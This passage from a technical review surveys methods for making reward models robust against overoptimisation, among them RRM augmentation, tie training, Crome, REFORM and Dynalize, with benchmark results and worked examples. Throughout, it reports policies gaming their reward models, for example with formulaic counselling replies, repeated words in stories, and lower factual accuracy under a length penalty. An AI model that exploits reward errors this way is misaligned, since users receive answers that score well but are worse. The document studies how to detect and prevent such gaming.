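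Ties limit this growth because each tie in which only one response has the phrase pulls the bonus b towards zero. Each original pair adds an expected 0.58 such ties. If the model gives the same bonus on and off topic, and nothing else separates the original responses, b settles where σ(b) = (0.10 + 0.29)/0.68, which gives b = 0.30.

Adding responses borrowed from other prompts weakens the link between artefact and preference but does not remove it. The reward model can still learn to give the artefact a bonus only in on-topic responses. It would then fit all the mixed pairs and all the ties, and the data would again place no limit on the size of the bonus. A policy could exploit this bonus in full, since it nearly always writes on-topic responses.

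The proof of the claim relies on two conditions. The first is that the label is independent of the artefact given the two responses, which is trivially true of an artefact such as length because the responses determine it. The second is that the label is independent of the artefact given the difference in quality, and the original pairs violate this condition.

In practice, RRM uses only some of the 14 new pairs. Liu and colleagues started with 700,000 preference pairs, scored a random half of the new ones with an ordinary reward model, and kept those where its prediction differed from the label by at least 0.2. This means they kept a mixed pair only if the model gave the on-topic response a probability of 80% or less of being preferred, and a tie only if it gave either response a probability of at least 70%. Together with the original pairs, this made 2.4 million pairs.

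The filter saves computation, but it also changes how often the winning response contains the phrase. Suppose the ordinary model adds 2.5 points for being on topic and 2 for the phrase. It gives an on-topic response a 92% chance of beating a borrowed one if neither has the phrase, but only 62% if the borrowed one has it. The surviving pairs in which only one response has the phrase are then exactly those where the losing response has it. Across the whole labelled set, the winner would have the phrase in only about a third of the pairs where one response has it and the other doesn't. Liu and colleagues' data shows a similar reversal for length. Around 60% of preferred responses were longer before augmentation, but afterwards preferred responses were shorter on average than rejected ones.

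### Results for RRM

Augmentation raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 80.61% to 84.15% for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model that compares two responses at a time. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6% on Chat Hard and from 78.5% to 83.9% on Safety, but fell from 94.58% to 90.62% on Reasoning. Liu and colleagues suggest that artefacts affect mathematics and code less. The fall could also partly reflect less reliance on a shortcut, since a model can score well on RewardBench's mathematics pairs by recognising the box around the correct answer.

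The effect on selected outputs was larger. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares answers to general instructions with GPT-4's, the length-adjusted win rate for best-of-64 sampling rose from 40.52% to 62.82%. The unadjusted win rate rose only from 57.6% to 63.0%, while the average answer shrank from 2,992 characters to 1,770, so most of the adjusted gain came from doing as well or better with much shorter answers. Going from best-of-8 to best-of-64 added 15 points to RRM's adjusted win rate and under 4 to the ordinary model's.

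The researchers also planted the phrase from the example above in 10% of preferred responses and trained an ordinary and an augmented reward model on this data. They then added the phrase to between 5% and 50% of a policy's candidate answers and checked how often best-of-n picked an answer containing it. This happened less often with the augmented model, and a similar test with an emoji gave the same result. Since all the candidates were on topic, this is evidence that a real network does not fully take the escape route described above. Networks share features between contexts, so training on off-topic pairs can also change how they score on-topic ones.

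Liu and colleagues also trained policies by direct preference optimisation on pairs that each reward model had labelled. They included ODIN, a reward model with separate outputs for quality and length, whose training penalises correlation between the quality score and length.

| Reward model | MT-Bench score | Adjusted win rate, AlpacaEval 2 | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.27 | 33.5% | 2,416 |
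| ODIN | 8.39 | 48.3% | 1,559 |
| RRM | 8.31 | 52.5% | 1,723 |
| RRM without ties | 8.44 | 51.7% | 1,722 |

ODIN and the version without ties scored slightly higher than RRM on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations. ODIN targets only length but recovered most of the improvement, which suggests that length was the main artefact in this data. The ties made little difference, perhaps because the filter had already selected mixed pairs that discourage reliance on artefacts.

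These comparisons don't control for the amount of training. The ordinary model and ODIN trained on 700,000 pairs and RRM on 2.4 million, for one epoch each, so RRM had more than three times as many training steps. The extra pairs contain no new human judgements, but the extra training alone could have changed the results. Training RRM on a random 700,000 of its pairs would have tested this.

Two other teams have since trained RRM models as baselines for their own methods. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* compares RRM with ordinary training in six settings, and *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does so in two. Chat Hard accuracy rose by 2 to 14 points in all eight settings and in both model sizes that Liu and colleagues tried. This consistency matters because Chat Hard contains many pairs in which the worse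 answer looks more impressive. Reasoning accuracy rose in seven of the eight new settings, so the fall in the original experiment may be specific to its data. Safety results were mixed. In Lu and colleagues' runs, safety accuracy fell by 9 points for a 9-billion-parameter model and 14 points for a 2-billion-parameter one, which would be expected if the borrowing rules sometimes reward unsafe answers.

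### Why ties shrink an artefact's weight

RRM's ties compare two irrelevant responses, so training on them can leave in place a bonus that applies only to on-topic responses. Tie training avoids this by pairing on-topic responses that are equally good but differ in their artefacts. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, give a theory of tie training for direct preference optimisation, and the same mathematics applies to a reward model that is a weighted sum of features.

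The developer picks the winner of each tie at random and adds the pair to the ordinary data, without changing the loss function. Averaged over the two possible labels, the loss at margin d is

−½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d) ≈ 0.69 + d²/8 for small d.

A tie therefore acts as a consistency penalty on the margin. Plain augmentation with paraphrases also includes such a penalty, but it weakens as the model becomes more confident, whereas the gradient from a tie grows with the margin, towards a limit of one half.

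To see how this affects an artefact, let q be the winner's lead in quality and a its lead in the artefact, with weights w_q and w_a in the reward model. Writing E for an average over pairs, training on unlimited data with small margins settles where

E[q²]·w_q + E[qa]·w_a = 2E[q]
E[qa]·w_q + E[a²]·w_a = 2E[a].

Solving for w_a gives a quantity proportional to E[q²]·E[a] − E[qa]·E[q]. According to Moya and colleagues, the weight can be non-zero because winners have more of the artefact on average (E[a] is not zero) or because the artefact is correlated with quality (E[qa] is not zero). These averages are properties of the data source, so collecting more pairs from the same source does not change the weight.

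However, w_a is zero if labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, depend only on quality, and margins are small. E[q] and E[a] then equal the same constant times E[q²] and E[qa] respectively, so the two terms cancel exactly, however strongly length and quality are correlated. Moya and colleagues claim only that the weight is "generically" non-zero, which allows for exceptions, but this exception is the standard assumption about preference data. The theory therefore matters when something else connects the artefact to the label, such as when annotators like the artefact for its own sake or the reward model represents quality poorly.

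Suppose q² and a² both average 1, qa averages 0.6 and the true weight on quality is 0.5. Winners should then lead by 0.25 in quality and 0.15 in the artefact. If they instead lead by 0.25 in both, the equations give each feature a weight of 0.31. If ties with an average a² of 5 then make up a quarter of the training pairs, the artefact's weight falls to 0.09 and the weight on quality rises to 0.45, close to its true value. The ties directly penalise only the artefact's weight, but the weight on quality rises because the two features are correlated.

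### Tests of tie training

Moya and colleagues tested the method on a language model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, which had to recommend one of two invented hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better. Other details, such as the building's age and the size of the lobby, were almost perfectly correlated with quality in training. The researchers then tested the model with this correlation intact, with it removed and with it reversed. The percentages are the share of correct choices, and ties made up an extra 30% in the runs that used them.

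| Training data | Intact | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties that differ little in irrelevant details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties that differ greatly in irrelevant details | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Accuracy on familiar data barely changed, so an ordinary held-out set would not have revealed the benefit. The runs with ties also had more data, which could have explained the benefit, but the researchers point out in an online post, *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, that the two kinds of tie gave different results with the same amount of data. In a separate experiment with a small neural network, accuracy under reversed correlations stayed at about 25% as the number of ordinary pairs increased from 2,000 to 128,000. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy rose to about 70% once there were 32,000 pairs.

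According to the post, labelling one of two nearly equal responses as slightly better, instead of treating them as a tie, would bring back the bias, because artefacts are most likely to sway a judge when the responses are nearly equal. A developer could also build pairs in which the better response has less of some artefact. These pairs reduce the artefact's weight faster than ties do, but only for artefacts that the developer can name and measure. They can also push the weight below zero, which in the case of length would make the model averse to long answers, whereas ties stop reducing the weight once it reaches zero.

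Tie training depends on annotators recognising equal quality. If they value an answer's extra length as much as 0.4 points of quality, they will call it equal to a shorter answer that is 0.4 points better, and training on those ties would preserve the length bonus. The researchers acknowledge this limit in the post and describe tie training as a remedy for models that generalise wrongly from sound labels. A commenter proposed using careful judgements to identify ties that could correct for hasty labels. The researchers agreed that this should reduce the weight on features that fool only hasty annotators.

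*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), a method for teaching language models new facts, labels ties in one direction to cancel the style bias in the ordinary pairs. Random labels would leave that bias in place. This works only if the bias in the ties matches the bias in the data, and it does not remove the effect of a correlation between style and facts.

### Which ties help most

Training on a tie changes the model only if the model scores the two responses differently. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) shows that, among methods that use only margins, choosing the ties with the largest absolute margins works best on average. The proof assumes that the model is a weighted sum of features, that changes to it are small, and that artefact differences follow a normal distribution like that of the ordinary data. RRM's filter is a rough version of this rule, since it drops ties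 on which the ordinary model's confidence is below 70%.

With 500 ties, this selection raised accuracy under reversed correlations from 74.6% to 92.1% on a hotel task, compared with choosing ties at random. On a task where the number of emojis had predicted the safer answer, it raised accuracy from 59.3% to 68.4%. On the hotel task, 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones.

Some ties increase the effect of artefacts on scores. Suppose a model gives a weight of 2 to length and 1 to bulleted lists, and a tie pairs a longer answer with one that has a list. The longer answer scores 1 higher, so training lowers the weight on length and raises the weight on lists by the same amount. If lists vary much more than length in ordinary responses, this change increases the artefacts' overall effect. In a linear simulation, the researchers' more demanding method, which estimates the effect of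 each tie, correctly predicted the direction of the effect for 99.8% of ties, including all those it predicted would backfire. The researchers controlled the artefacts in their tests, and they leave open how to build reliable ties from natural data.

### Edits that change one quality

Crome, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, adds edited answers to teach a reward model what makes an on-topic answer good, which borrowed responses and ties don't do. A language model first lists the qualities that matter for a prompt, such as factual accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites an answer to change one of them and affect the others as little as possible. Crome pairs weak answers with improved versions and strong answers with damaged versions, and labels the better answer in each pair as preferred.

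An edit often changes artefacts such as length as well. A clearer answer may also be longer, so the edited pairs could teach the model to reward length. Crome therefore puts both the edited and the original pairs under unrelated prompts, where neither answer has any value, and labels them ties. As in RRM, an ordinary reward model then filters the results, keeping pairs on which it is wrong or uncertain.

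The researchers trained ordinary, RRM and Crome models from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on the public UltraFeedback dataset. The table gives accuracies averaged over three runs, for models that compare two responses and for models that score each response separately.

| Reward model | Held-out UltraFeedback pairs | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing pairs: ordinary | 74.6% | 81.2% | 60.0% |
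| Comparing pairs: RRM | 75.2% | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| Comparing pairs: Crome | 74.0% | 87.8% | 72.7% |
| Scoring singly: ordinary | 74.6% | 79.1% | 61.5% |
| Scoring singly: RRM | 74.8% | 83.5% | 65.7% |
| Scoring singly: Crome | 74.0% | 85.5% | 69.8% |

A developer choosing between these models by held-out accuracy would have picked RRM over Crome, even though Crome was far more accurate on reWordBench's altered inputs. Most of Crome's lead over RRM on RewardBench came from Safety and, when comparing pairs, also from Reasoning. On Chat Hard, Crome did slightly better than RRM when comparing pairs but 3 points worse when scoring responses individually.

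The researchers also used the reward models to pick the best of n answers, and GPT-4 judged the picks against each other. Against RRM, Crome won 28% of comparisons and lost 14% at n = 4, and won 45% and lost 22% at n = 32. Crome won about 67% of the decided comparisons at every n, so its advantage held across values of n, as the researchers claim, but didn't grow. The gap between wins and losses widened because there were fewer ties. Crome's record against the ordinary reward model was almost identical, so RRM showed no visible advantage over that model in this test, despite its better benchmark accuracy.

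The safety results were less encouraging. On WildGuardTest, a set of harmful and harmless prompts, harmful prompts succeeded between 32% and 33% of the time at best-of-2 with all three reward models. At best-of-32, the rate rose to 42.1% with the ordinary model, 41.7% with RRM and 39.4% with Crome. Choosing from more answers therefore made the chosen answers less safe with every reward model, though the increase was smallest with Crome.

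### Artefacts from the editor

If a language model writes the edits, its writing habits may introduce new artefacts. When it adds a missing fact to an answer, it might also add a heading or make the tone more confident, and the reward model could learn to reward the tone. The Crome paper acknowledges that language models can't always change one quality in isolation, and that imperfect edits add noise.

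The design gives some protection against rewarding the editor's style, because edited answers win when the edit improves them and lose when it damages them. If improving and damaging edits are equally common, a habit that appears in all of the editor's writing will appear as often in winning answers as in losing ones. Ties under unrelated prompts are meant to cancel the effect of habits that appear only in improvements, but they share the weakness of RRM's ties, since a reward model could learn to reward the editor's style only in on-topic answers.

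A comparison of different kinds of ties is consistent with this concern. Every version of Crome with ties did better than edits alone, whereas ties made little difference in RRM. Ties under unrelated prompts gave the best results on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best version used on-topic ties, made by rewriting a rejected answer to match the content of the preferred one. Such ties close the loophole but depend more on the editor, because an error in the rewritten content makes the label wrong.

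The researchers also had a weaker model, Gemma 3 27B, write the edits instead of Gemini 2.0 Flash. Crome still did better than RRM, which they take as a sign that its strength comes from the causal method and not just the editor's knowledge. But its lead shrank from 5.3 points to 2.6 on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench, so half or more of the advantage depended on the stronger editor. The test also doesn't show whether either editor left artefacts that a policy could exploit, because neither benchmark would detect a pattern that appears only in the edits.

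Rewriting twice is a more direct remedy. RATE, a method for measuring which features a reward model responds to, compares a rewritten answer with a rewrite of that rewrite, so both versions contain artefacts of rewriting. To measure the effect of length, for instance, it uses a language model to lengthen an answer and then shorten the result. Lu and colleagues use this technique to test their own reward models, and a developer could build training pairs the same way. Such pairs would cancel artefacts that appear in every rewrite, but not those that accompany a particular change.

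### Rewarding relevance directly

Lu and colleagues try to strengthen the influence of the prompt without creating any preference pairs. They train a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from a response. Each prompt comes with four responses from different sources, whose styles vary while their subject stays the same, so the decoder should learn to ignore style. Its reconstruction error, s, is low when a response reflects the prompt closely. The reward model then trains with the loss

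−log σ(d + k·(s_preferred − s_rejected)),

where k sets the strength. Compared with ordinary training, this subtracts k·s from the score of each response, which rewards relevance.

On RewardBench, weighted by the number of pairs in each category, Lu and colleagues' 9-billion-parameter model scored 86.8%, compared with 85.9% for RRM and 83.2% for ordinary training. At 2 billion parameters, RRM scored higher, with 75.5% against 74.5%. Lu and colleagues report results for the best-performing k, which may overstate how well their method performs. They also had to adapt RRM's ties to a model that scores responses singly, by penalising the squared difference between the scores. With best-of-8 sampling, their method's length-adjusted win rate was 49.9%, only slightly above the 48.3% for ordinary training.

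Relevance is a poor guide to safety, because a refusal can look less relevant than a harmful answer. Lu and colleagues therefore switch off the extra term when it strongly favours the rejected response. Safety accuracy was still slightly lower than with ordinary training, but well above that of their version of RRM. A response can also be relevant but wrong, so the method still relies on human labels for factual accuracy.

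### Reweighting existing pairs

Another way to weaken an artefact is to reweight the existing pairs. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) estimate how giving more weight to a training pair would change the reward model's loss on different parts of a benchmark. They call this estimate the pair's susceptibility. They use the susceptibilities to calculate the smallest set of weight changes that should produce a desired change in the benchmark losses, then retrain the model on the reweighted pairs.

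The experiment used RM-Bench, where the correct answer has the longer or more heavily formatted style in Easy pairs and the wrong answer has it in Hard pairs. Targeting higher loss on Easy pairs and lower loss on Hard pairs raised a 9-billion-parameter model's Hard accuracy from 42.4% to 56.6%. Easy accuracy fell from 87.6% to 73.6%, and overall accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2, fell from 77.4% to 76.0%. The method mainly traded Easy accuracy for Hard accuracy, although the smaller gap between them does mean that the model relies less on style. Because the same benchmark both defined the target and measured the gain, the 14-point improvement on Hard pairs probably overstates the benefit elsewhere.

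Unlike augmentation, reweighting can't add missing evidence. In the example with the planted phrase, no on-topic pair has the phrase on the losing side, so positive weights can reduce the phrase's influence but can't provide a counterexample. The calculated weights were negative for about 5% of pairs, and the researchers reversed the labels of those pairs. Reversing labels creates counterexamples, but it can also teach the model that a worse answer is better.

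Working with existing pairs lets a developer trace side effects to particular examples. In the safety part of RM-Bench that tests whether a model favours answering harmless requests, Easy accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Using the weights, the researchers identified a small class of training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal, and an ablation confirmed that these pairs were largely responsible. A target that treated each subject separately gave a smaller gain on Hard pairs (10.2 points) but raised overall accuracy by 1.7 points. It also lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 4.3 points, three times the loss under the simpler target.

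## Whether regularised reward models withstand optimisation

The case for smoothing and augmentation as defences against overoptimisation rests on three claims:

1. Overoptimisation exploits errors in the reward model.
2. Regularising the training data reduces error on pairs like the training pairs.
3. The improvement carries over to outputs that only an optimised policy produces.

Overoptimisation, almost by definition, exploits errors in the reward model. Many experiments have found that regularisers reduce error on pairs similar to the training data, though some regularisers slightly lower accuracy on those pairs. Few experiments have tested whether the improvement carries over to the outputs of an optimised policy, and their results are less encouraging.

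### Errors that slow progress and errors that reverse it

A reward model's score can be treated as true quality plus an error. If the average score rises during training while true quality falls, the average error must have risen by more than the score. We can't tell from this which errors matter, and many are fairly harmless.

Suppose true quality and the reward model's error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Best-of-n picks the output with the highest score, which is the sum of the two. On average, true quality makes up half of the winner's lead in score, however large n is, so it keeps rising at half the rate of the score. Halving the error's standard deviation would raise that share to 80%. A regulariser that did this would make optimisation more efficient, but it would not be preventing a decline, since true quality rises without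 it too.

Quality falls only if harmful errors are concentrated among the highest-scoring outputs. Suppose a phrase makes an output worse but raises its score above that of any output without the phrase. The table shows how often best-of-n would pick an output with the phrase, depending on how rarely the starting policy produces it.

| n | KL divergence | Phrase in 1 output per 1,000 | Phrase in 1 output per 1,000,000 |
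|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.6% | 0.002% |
| 64 | 3.2 | 6.2% | 0.006% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 12,500 | 8.4 | over 99.9% | 1.2% |

A held-out test would barely reveal errors on even the more common phrase. The phrase would appear in about one pair in 500, so a reward model that got every such pair wrong would lose only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy.

### Tests that reach an optimised policy's outputs

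Best-of-n is most informative when researchers track quality as n increases. At n = 16 or 64, it mostly tests for reward model errors on the starting policy's ordinary outputs. This limits what the best-of-n results for reWordBench's consistency penalty, RRM and Crome can establish, since none used n above 64.

A long reinforcement learning run is a harder test of a reward model because it repeatedly makes high-scoring outputs more probable and samples again, so a phrase that starts at one in a million can end up in most outputs. Researchers need to measure quality throughout the run, because a single score at the end doesn't show whether quality peaked earlier. The rising gold score under iterative data smoothing is the best result of this kind for a regularised reward model.

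Gold rewards make such frequent measurement affordable but miss any bias that the gold model shares with the reward model. Human raters can catch some of these biases but cost much more. External benchmarks scored by language models are a cheaper compromise.

Researchers should compare policies at the same KL divergence as well as at the same training step, whichever measure they use, because a regulariser that only shrinks the reward scores can delay a decline without correcting any error.

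In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured a reward model's accuracy on the outputs of policies in training. They trained the model both to score the responses in its preference data and to predict each next token in them. They called a policy's response unsupported if it contained a token to which the model gave almost no probability. They then paired each response with the starting policy's answer to the same prompt and used a gold reward model to determine which was better.

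The reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.91% of pairs with supported responses, about the same as on its ordinary test set, but on only 58.10% of pairs with unsupported responses. The proportion of unsupported responses grew as training went on, so ordinary test accuracy became steadily less relevant.

Part of that drop may be due to timing, because unsupported responses come disproportionately from late in training, when the reward model scores the optimised response higher in nearly every pair. Its accuracy then roughly equals the share of optimised responses that are actually better, which is low when the policy has overoptimised. Even so, the experiment is direct evidence that accuracy on familiar outputs does not automatically carry over to unfamiliar ones.

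The experiment also used a regulariser. All the policies trained against reward models that had learned to predict text alongside the scores, a technique that earlier work had credited with better generalisation. Ordinary reinforcement learning still led to overoptimisation. The experiment had no unregularised reward model for comparison, so it can't show whether the technique delayed overoptimisation.

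*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) showed that leading reward models can also score meaningless text higher than good answers.

### Training on failures found by search

Most augmentation relies on alterations that a developer thinks of in advance. Searching for outputs that the reward model scores wrongly should bring the training data closer to what an optimised policy will produce. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use the reward model to guide the search. Their method, REFORM, works as follows:

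1. Select the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which earlier work suggests have the most influence on a reward model.
2. For each prompt, write a new good response with a policy trained on the preferences. At each step, choose from the policy's most probable next tokens the one that most lowers the reward model's score, with some allowance for fluency.
3. Write a new bad response with a policy trained on reversed preferences, choosing tokens that raise the score.
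4. Keep a good response if it scores below the original rejected response, and a bad one if it scores above the original preferred response.
5. Add the corrected pairs to the original data and train a new reward model.

The method's weak point is its assumption that a low-scoring response from a good policy is still good. If 20 of a policy's 1,000 responses are bad, and the reward model gives low scores to 80% of those and 5% of the good ones, the search would find 16 bad responses and 49 good ones. The reward model would then be right about roughly a quarter of its supposed failures. Pathmanathan and Huang had Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 check whether responses were still good or bad as intended, and they suggest adding human labels in practice. Their reported dataset sizes also imply exactly two new pairs for every pair selected, so either step 4 removed nothing or the totals were counted before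 filtering.

With REFORM, accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on HH-RLHF and from 68.75% to 67.01% on BeaverTails, a safety dataset. Each figure comes from 512 test pairs and has a standard error of about 2 points, so accuracy may not have changed. The researchers also tested four alterations: padding, repeated harmful phrases, misspelt harmful words and harmful words in capitals. On average, reward models trained with REFORM lost less accuracy than ordinary ones or those trained with RRM, although they did slightly worse on capitals. REFORM needed 46,790 pairs on HH-RLHF, compared with 340,296 for RRM.

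Policies trained with REFORM's reward model gave slightly less harmful answers, as judged by Gemini, with similar fluency. This held for best-of-16 sampling, reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation. But best-of-16 sampling applies little optimisation pressure, and the researchers stopped reinforcement learning early. The results suggest that REFORM helps a little under moderate optimisation, but they don't show whether it moves the point at which quality starts to fall. Pathmanathan and Huang say that finding every failure in text could be intractable, and they do not claim universal robustness.

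Experiments on a larger set of reward models give some idea of how far such training generalises. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) built 1,203 pairs, each with a good answer and one that contains a deliberate flaw, such as a fake authority or a missing caveat. Many of the pairs concern law and compliance, and the two answers in a pair have similar lengths. As a baseline for their own method, the researchers fine-tuned eight existing reward models on some of these pairs mixed with ordinary preference data.

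When the training data had five ordinary pairs for every flawed one, average accuracy on each model's weakest categories rose from 62.3% to 69.6%. Two models gained 14 and 17 points, and the other six gained between 2 and 8. But training on examples of some flaws did little for a related weakness. On the hard pairs of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more impressive style, average accuracy rose by only 0.6 points.

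That result may understate what augmentation can do, because the training split held only about 160 flawed pairs. The researchers' method used the same split more effectively. It finds the directions in the reward model's internal representation that distinguish flawed answers from good ones and removes them from the final scoring layer. Accuracy on the weakest categories reached 86.2%, which is 16.6 points above the fine-tuned models according to the paper's table, but 13.7 according to its text. The researchers did not train policies with either set of reward models, so a policy optimised against either set might still have learned to exploit errors in the rewards.

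### Retraining on a policy's own exploits

The most direct test of failure-driven augmentation used exploits that a policy had found during reinforcement learning. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model for 200 steps on each of two tasks. The first was writing a counsellor's next reply to a patient, with a reward model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. The second was writing short stories, with a reward model trained on readers' preferences between stories.

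The researchers measured quality with outside benchmarks. MindEval rates counselling sessions with 50 simulated patients from 1 to 6, and EQ-Bench Creative Writing rates stories from 0 to 100. The researchers compared training on the reward model alone with training that added their own method, Dynalize.

| Training | MindEval, peak | MindEval, final | EQ-Bench, peak | EQ-Bench, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
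| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The reward model's score kept rising in both tasks while the benchmark scores peaked and fell. Two other language models rated the same counselling sessions, and their scores showed the same pattern, with declines from 3.85 to 3.54 and from 3.90 to 3.36. About half of the decline in counselling came from one of MindEval's five criteria, which covers whether replies sound natural rather than formulaic. The score for clinical accuracy fell much less.

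The policy's outputs became visibly formulaic. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and by the end nearly every story contained the word "galactic". Patterns also spread to the policy's reasoning, which the reward model never scored. The share of reasoning traces that named the Reddit forum that the story prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

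Some of these patterns are hard to correct with preference pairs because they are harmful only when repeated across many replies. An annotator comparing two replies has no reason to object to one that begins with "Okay". Baldo and colleagues also tried training on conversations with up to four replies, so that the reward model's input would include earlier repetitions, but MindEval scores still rose and then fell.

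Dynalize adds penalties during policy training and leaves the reward model unchanged. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores, looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to score highly, and writes a rule against at most one new habit. A smaller model checks every response against the current rules, and each violation lowers the score by 0.5 points. The counselling run produced 20 rules. At the end of training, replies from the policy trained on the reward model alone broke more than four of these rules on average, while replies from the policy trained with Dynalize broke fewer than two.

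These rules gave the researchers a list of exploits with examples, which failure-driven augmentation needs. For the counselling task, they built about 15,000 new pairs from responses produced in training. In each pair, the preferred response broke no rules and scored in the top quarter under the original reward model, and the rejected response to the same prompt broke at least one rule. They added these to the original 30,000 or so pairs and retrained the reward model.

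Test accuracy barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%. For a new policy trained against the retrained model, MindEval again rose and then fell while the reward-model score kept climbing. Running Dynalize with the retrained model produced 15 rules, which the researchers describe as mostly different from the earlier ones. They conclude that correcting specific biases will probably leave a policy with other ways to exploit the reward model.

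The continued decline is strong evidence against relying on one round of retraining. The evidence that the exploits changed is weaker. At least five of the 15 new rules closely resemble old ones, including rules against asking several questions at once and against restating the patient's words at length, so retraining seems not to have removed those exploits. The lists could also differ by chance, because a language model wrote them from small samples. The multi-turn run used the original reward model, yet its rules also overlapped only partly with the first list. Repeating the first run would have shown how much the lists vary without retraining.

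One new rule, which penalises replies of a word or two that end a conversation coldly, such as "Night.", looks like a side effect of the retraining. Most of the original rules targeted some form of padding, so the new pairs probably favoured shorter replies, and the reward model may have learned to score short replies too highly.

The way the researchers built the pairs may have weakened the correction. Every preferred response had to score highly under the original reward model, so the new data could reinforce any bias that the rules had missed. Pairs labelled by psychologists or several rounds of retraining might have worked better. The study also covers only two tasks, with one reward model each, and tests retraining on only one of them. It relies on language models as judges and reports no repeated training runs. It did not test label smoothing, ties or borrowed responses, any of which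 might have delayed the decline.

### When suppressing one artefact strengthens another

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give a general explanation of why a targeted correction can fail. Artefacts tend to be correlated with each other and partly informative about quality. If a developer removes the reward for one artefact, a policy can still gain reward through the others and may use them more. The developer will miss this if they check the correction on a fixed dataset instead of on the optimised policy's outputs.

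As a small example of how this can happen, suppose length and expressed confidence, measured in standard deviations, are each normally distributed in the starting policy's outputs. Their correlation is −0.5 because longer answers contain more hedging. The reward model adds 1 point per standard deviation of length and 0.5 per standard deviation of confidence. With a KL weight of 1, optimisation shifts each feature's average by that feature's reward weight plus the correlation times the other feature's reward weight.

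| Weights in the reward model | Change in length | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Length 1, confidence 0.5 | +0.75 | 0 |
| Length 0, confidence 0.5 | −0.25 | +0.50 |
| Length 0.5, confidence 0.25 | +0.38 | 0 |

Removing the weight on length makes the policy more confident, even though the weight on confidence stays the same. The reward for length had led the policy to add enough hedging to cancel the effect of the reward for confidence.

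The effect of the correction depends on the sign of the correlation. If longer answers were more confident, with a correlation of +0.5, removing the weight on length would reduce the rise in confidence from 1 to 0.5, so the correction would help with both length and confidence. Lamparth and colleagues define redirection as any change in the average of another artefact, including a decrease. A correction that made answers both shorter and less flattering would therefore count as redirection. If it also improved true reward, they would call it a contaminated success instead of a substitution.

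The main experiment trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning, with four random seeds per setting. A length penalty subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. As the penalty rose from 0 to 8, the average answer shortened from 204 tokens to 170. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Stated confidence also became a worse guide to whether an answer was correct. Without the penalty, training left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused these changes.

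Accuracy fell much more than confidence rose, so the harm is clearer than its explanation. A heavy penalty on length might damage answers directly, for instance by discouraging the policy from working through a question before answering. That would be overcorrection, and the slightly higher confidence would be a by-product. Flattery, the other artefact the researchers tracked, did not change significantly. They had reason to think it might, because in a separate set of 14,375 answers about personal disputes, those that took the user's side were 124.5 characters shorter on average.

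The researchers also retested two published corrections. The first removes the trend between length and score from a finished reward model. Across all prompts on AlpacaEval, it cut the average strength of the correlation from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-n chooses among answers to the same prompt, and within a prompt the four strongest of the five reward models favoured shorter answers after correction. For three of them, the new correlation was stronger than the original. Length-adjusted win rates fell below the uncorrected level in two cases and rose in two others. The second correction, which removes a bias from the reward model's internal representation, still improved true reward for four of the five models.

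Lamparth and colleagues also prove a limit on what can be learned from a fixed dataset. They hold the dataset, the reward model, the correction and the true reward constant and vary only the starting policy. Four different starting policies produce a clean success, a success with redirection, a substitution and an overcorrection. Every score computed on the fixed dataset is the same in all four cases, even if it uses the true reward. The example with length and confidence shows why this is possible, since changing the correlation in the starting policy's outputs from −0.5 to +0.5 reverses the side effect without altering any benchmark pair.

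The theorem shows only that such cases exist, so benchmark accuracy can still be informative on average, but a benchmark alone can't show that a correction works. The researchers recommend testing with at least two starting policies from different model families and tracking length, confidence and flattery in the optimised outputs, though this test covers only the artefacts it measures. They surveyed 30 published works on reducing such biases, and none reported enough to rule out substitution.

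### Methods that target many artefacts or none by name

Smoothing, input noise, ties and borrowed responses don't target one particular artefact, so the argument about substitution applies to them less directly. In the last row of the table above, halving both weights halves the growth in length but does not change confidence.

However, a regulariser has to shrink the reward model's weights on artefacts more than its weight on quality. Halving every weight has the same effect as doubling the KL weight, so the policy moves less but in the same direction. Two methods can shrink the artefact weights more without a list of artefacts. Labelling equally good responses as ties does this for any artefact that differs between the responses, and RRM's borrowed responses do it, at least in part, for any artefact that remains when a response is paired with another prompt.

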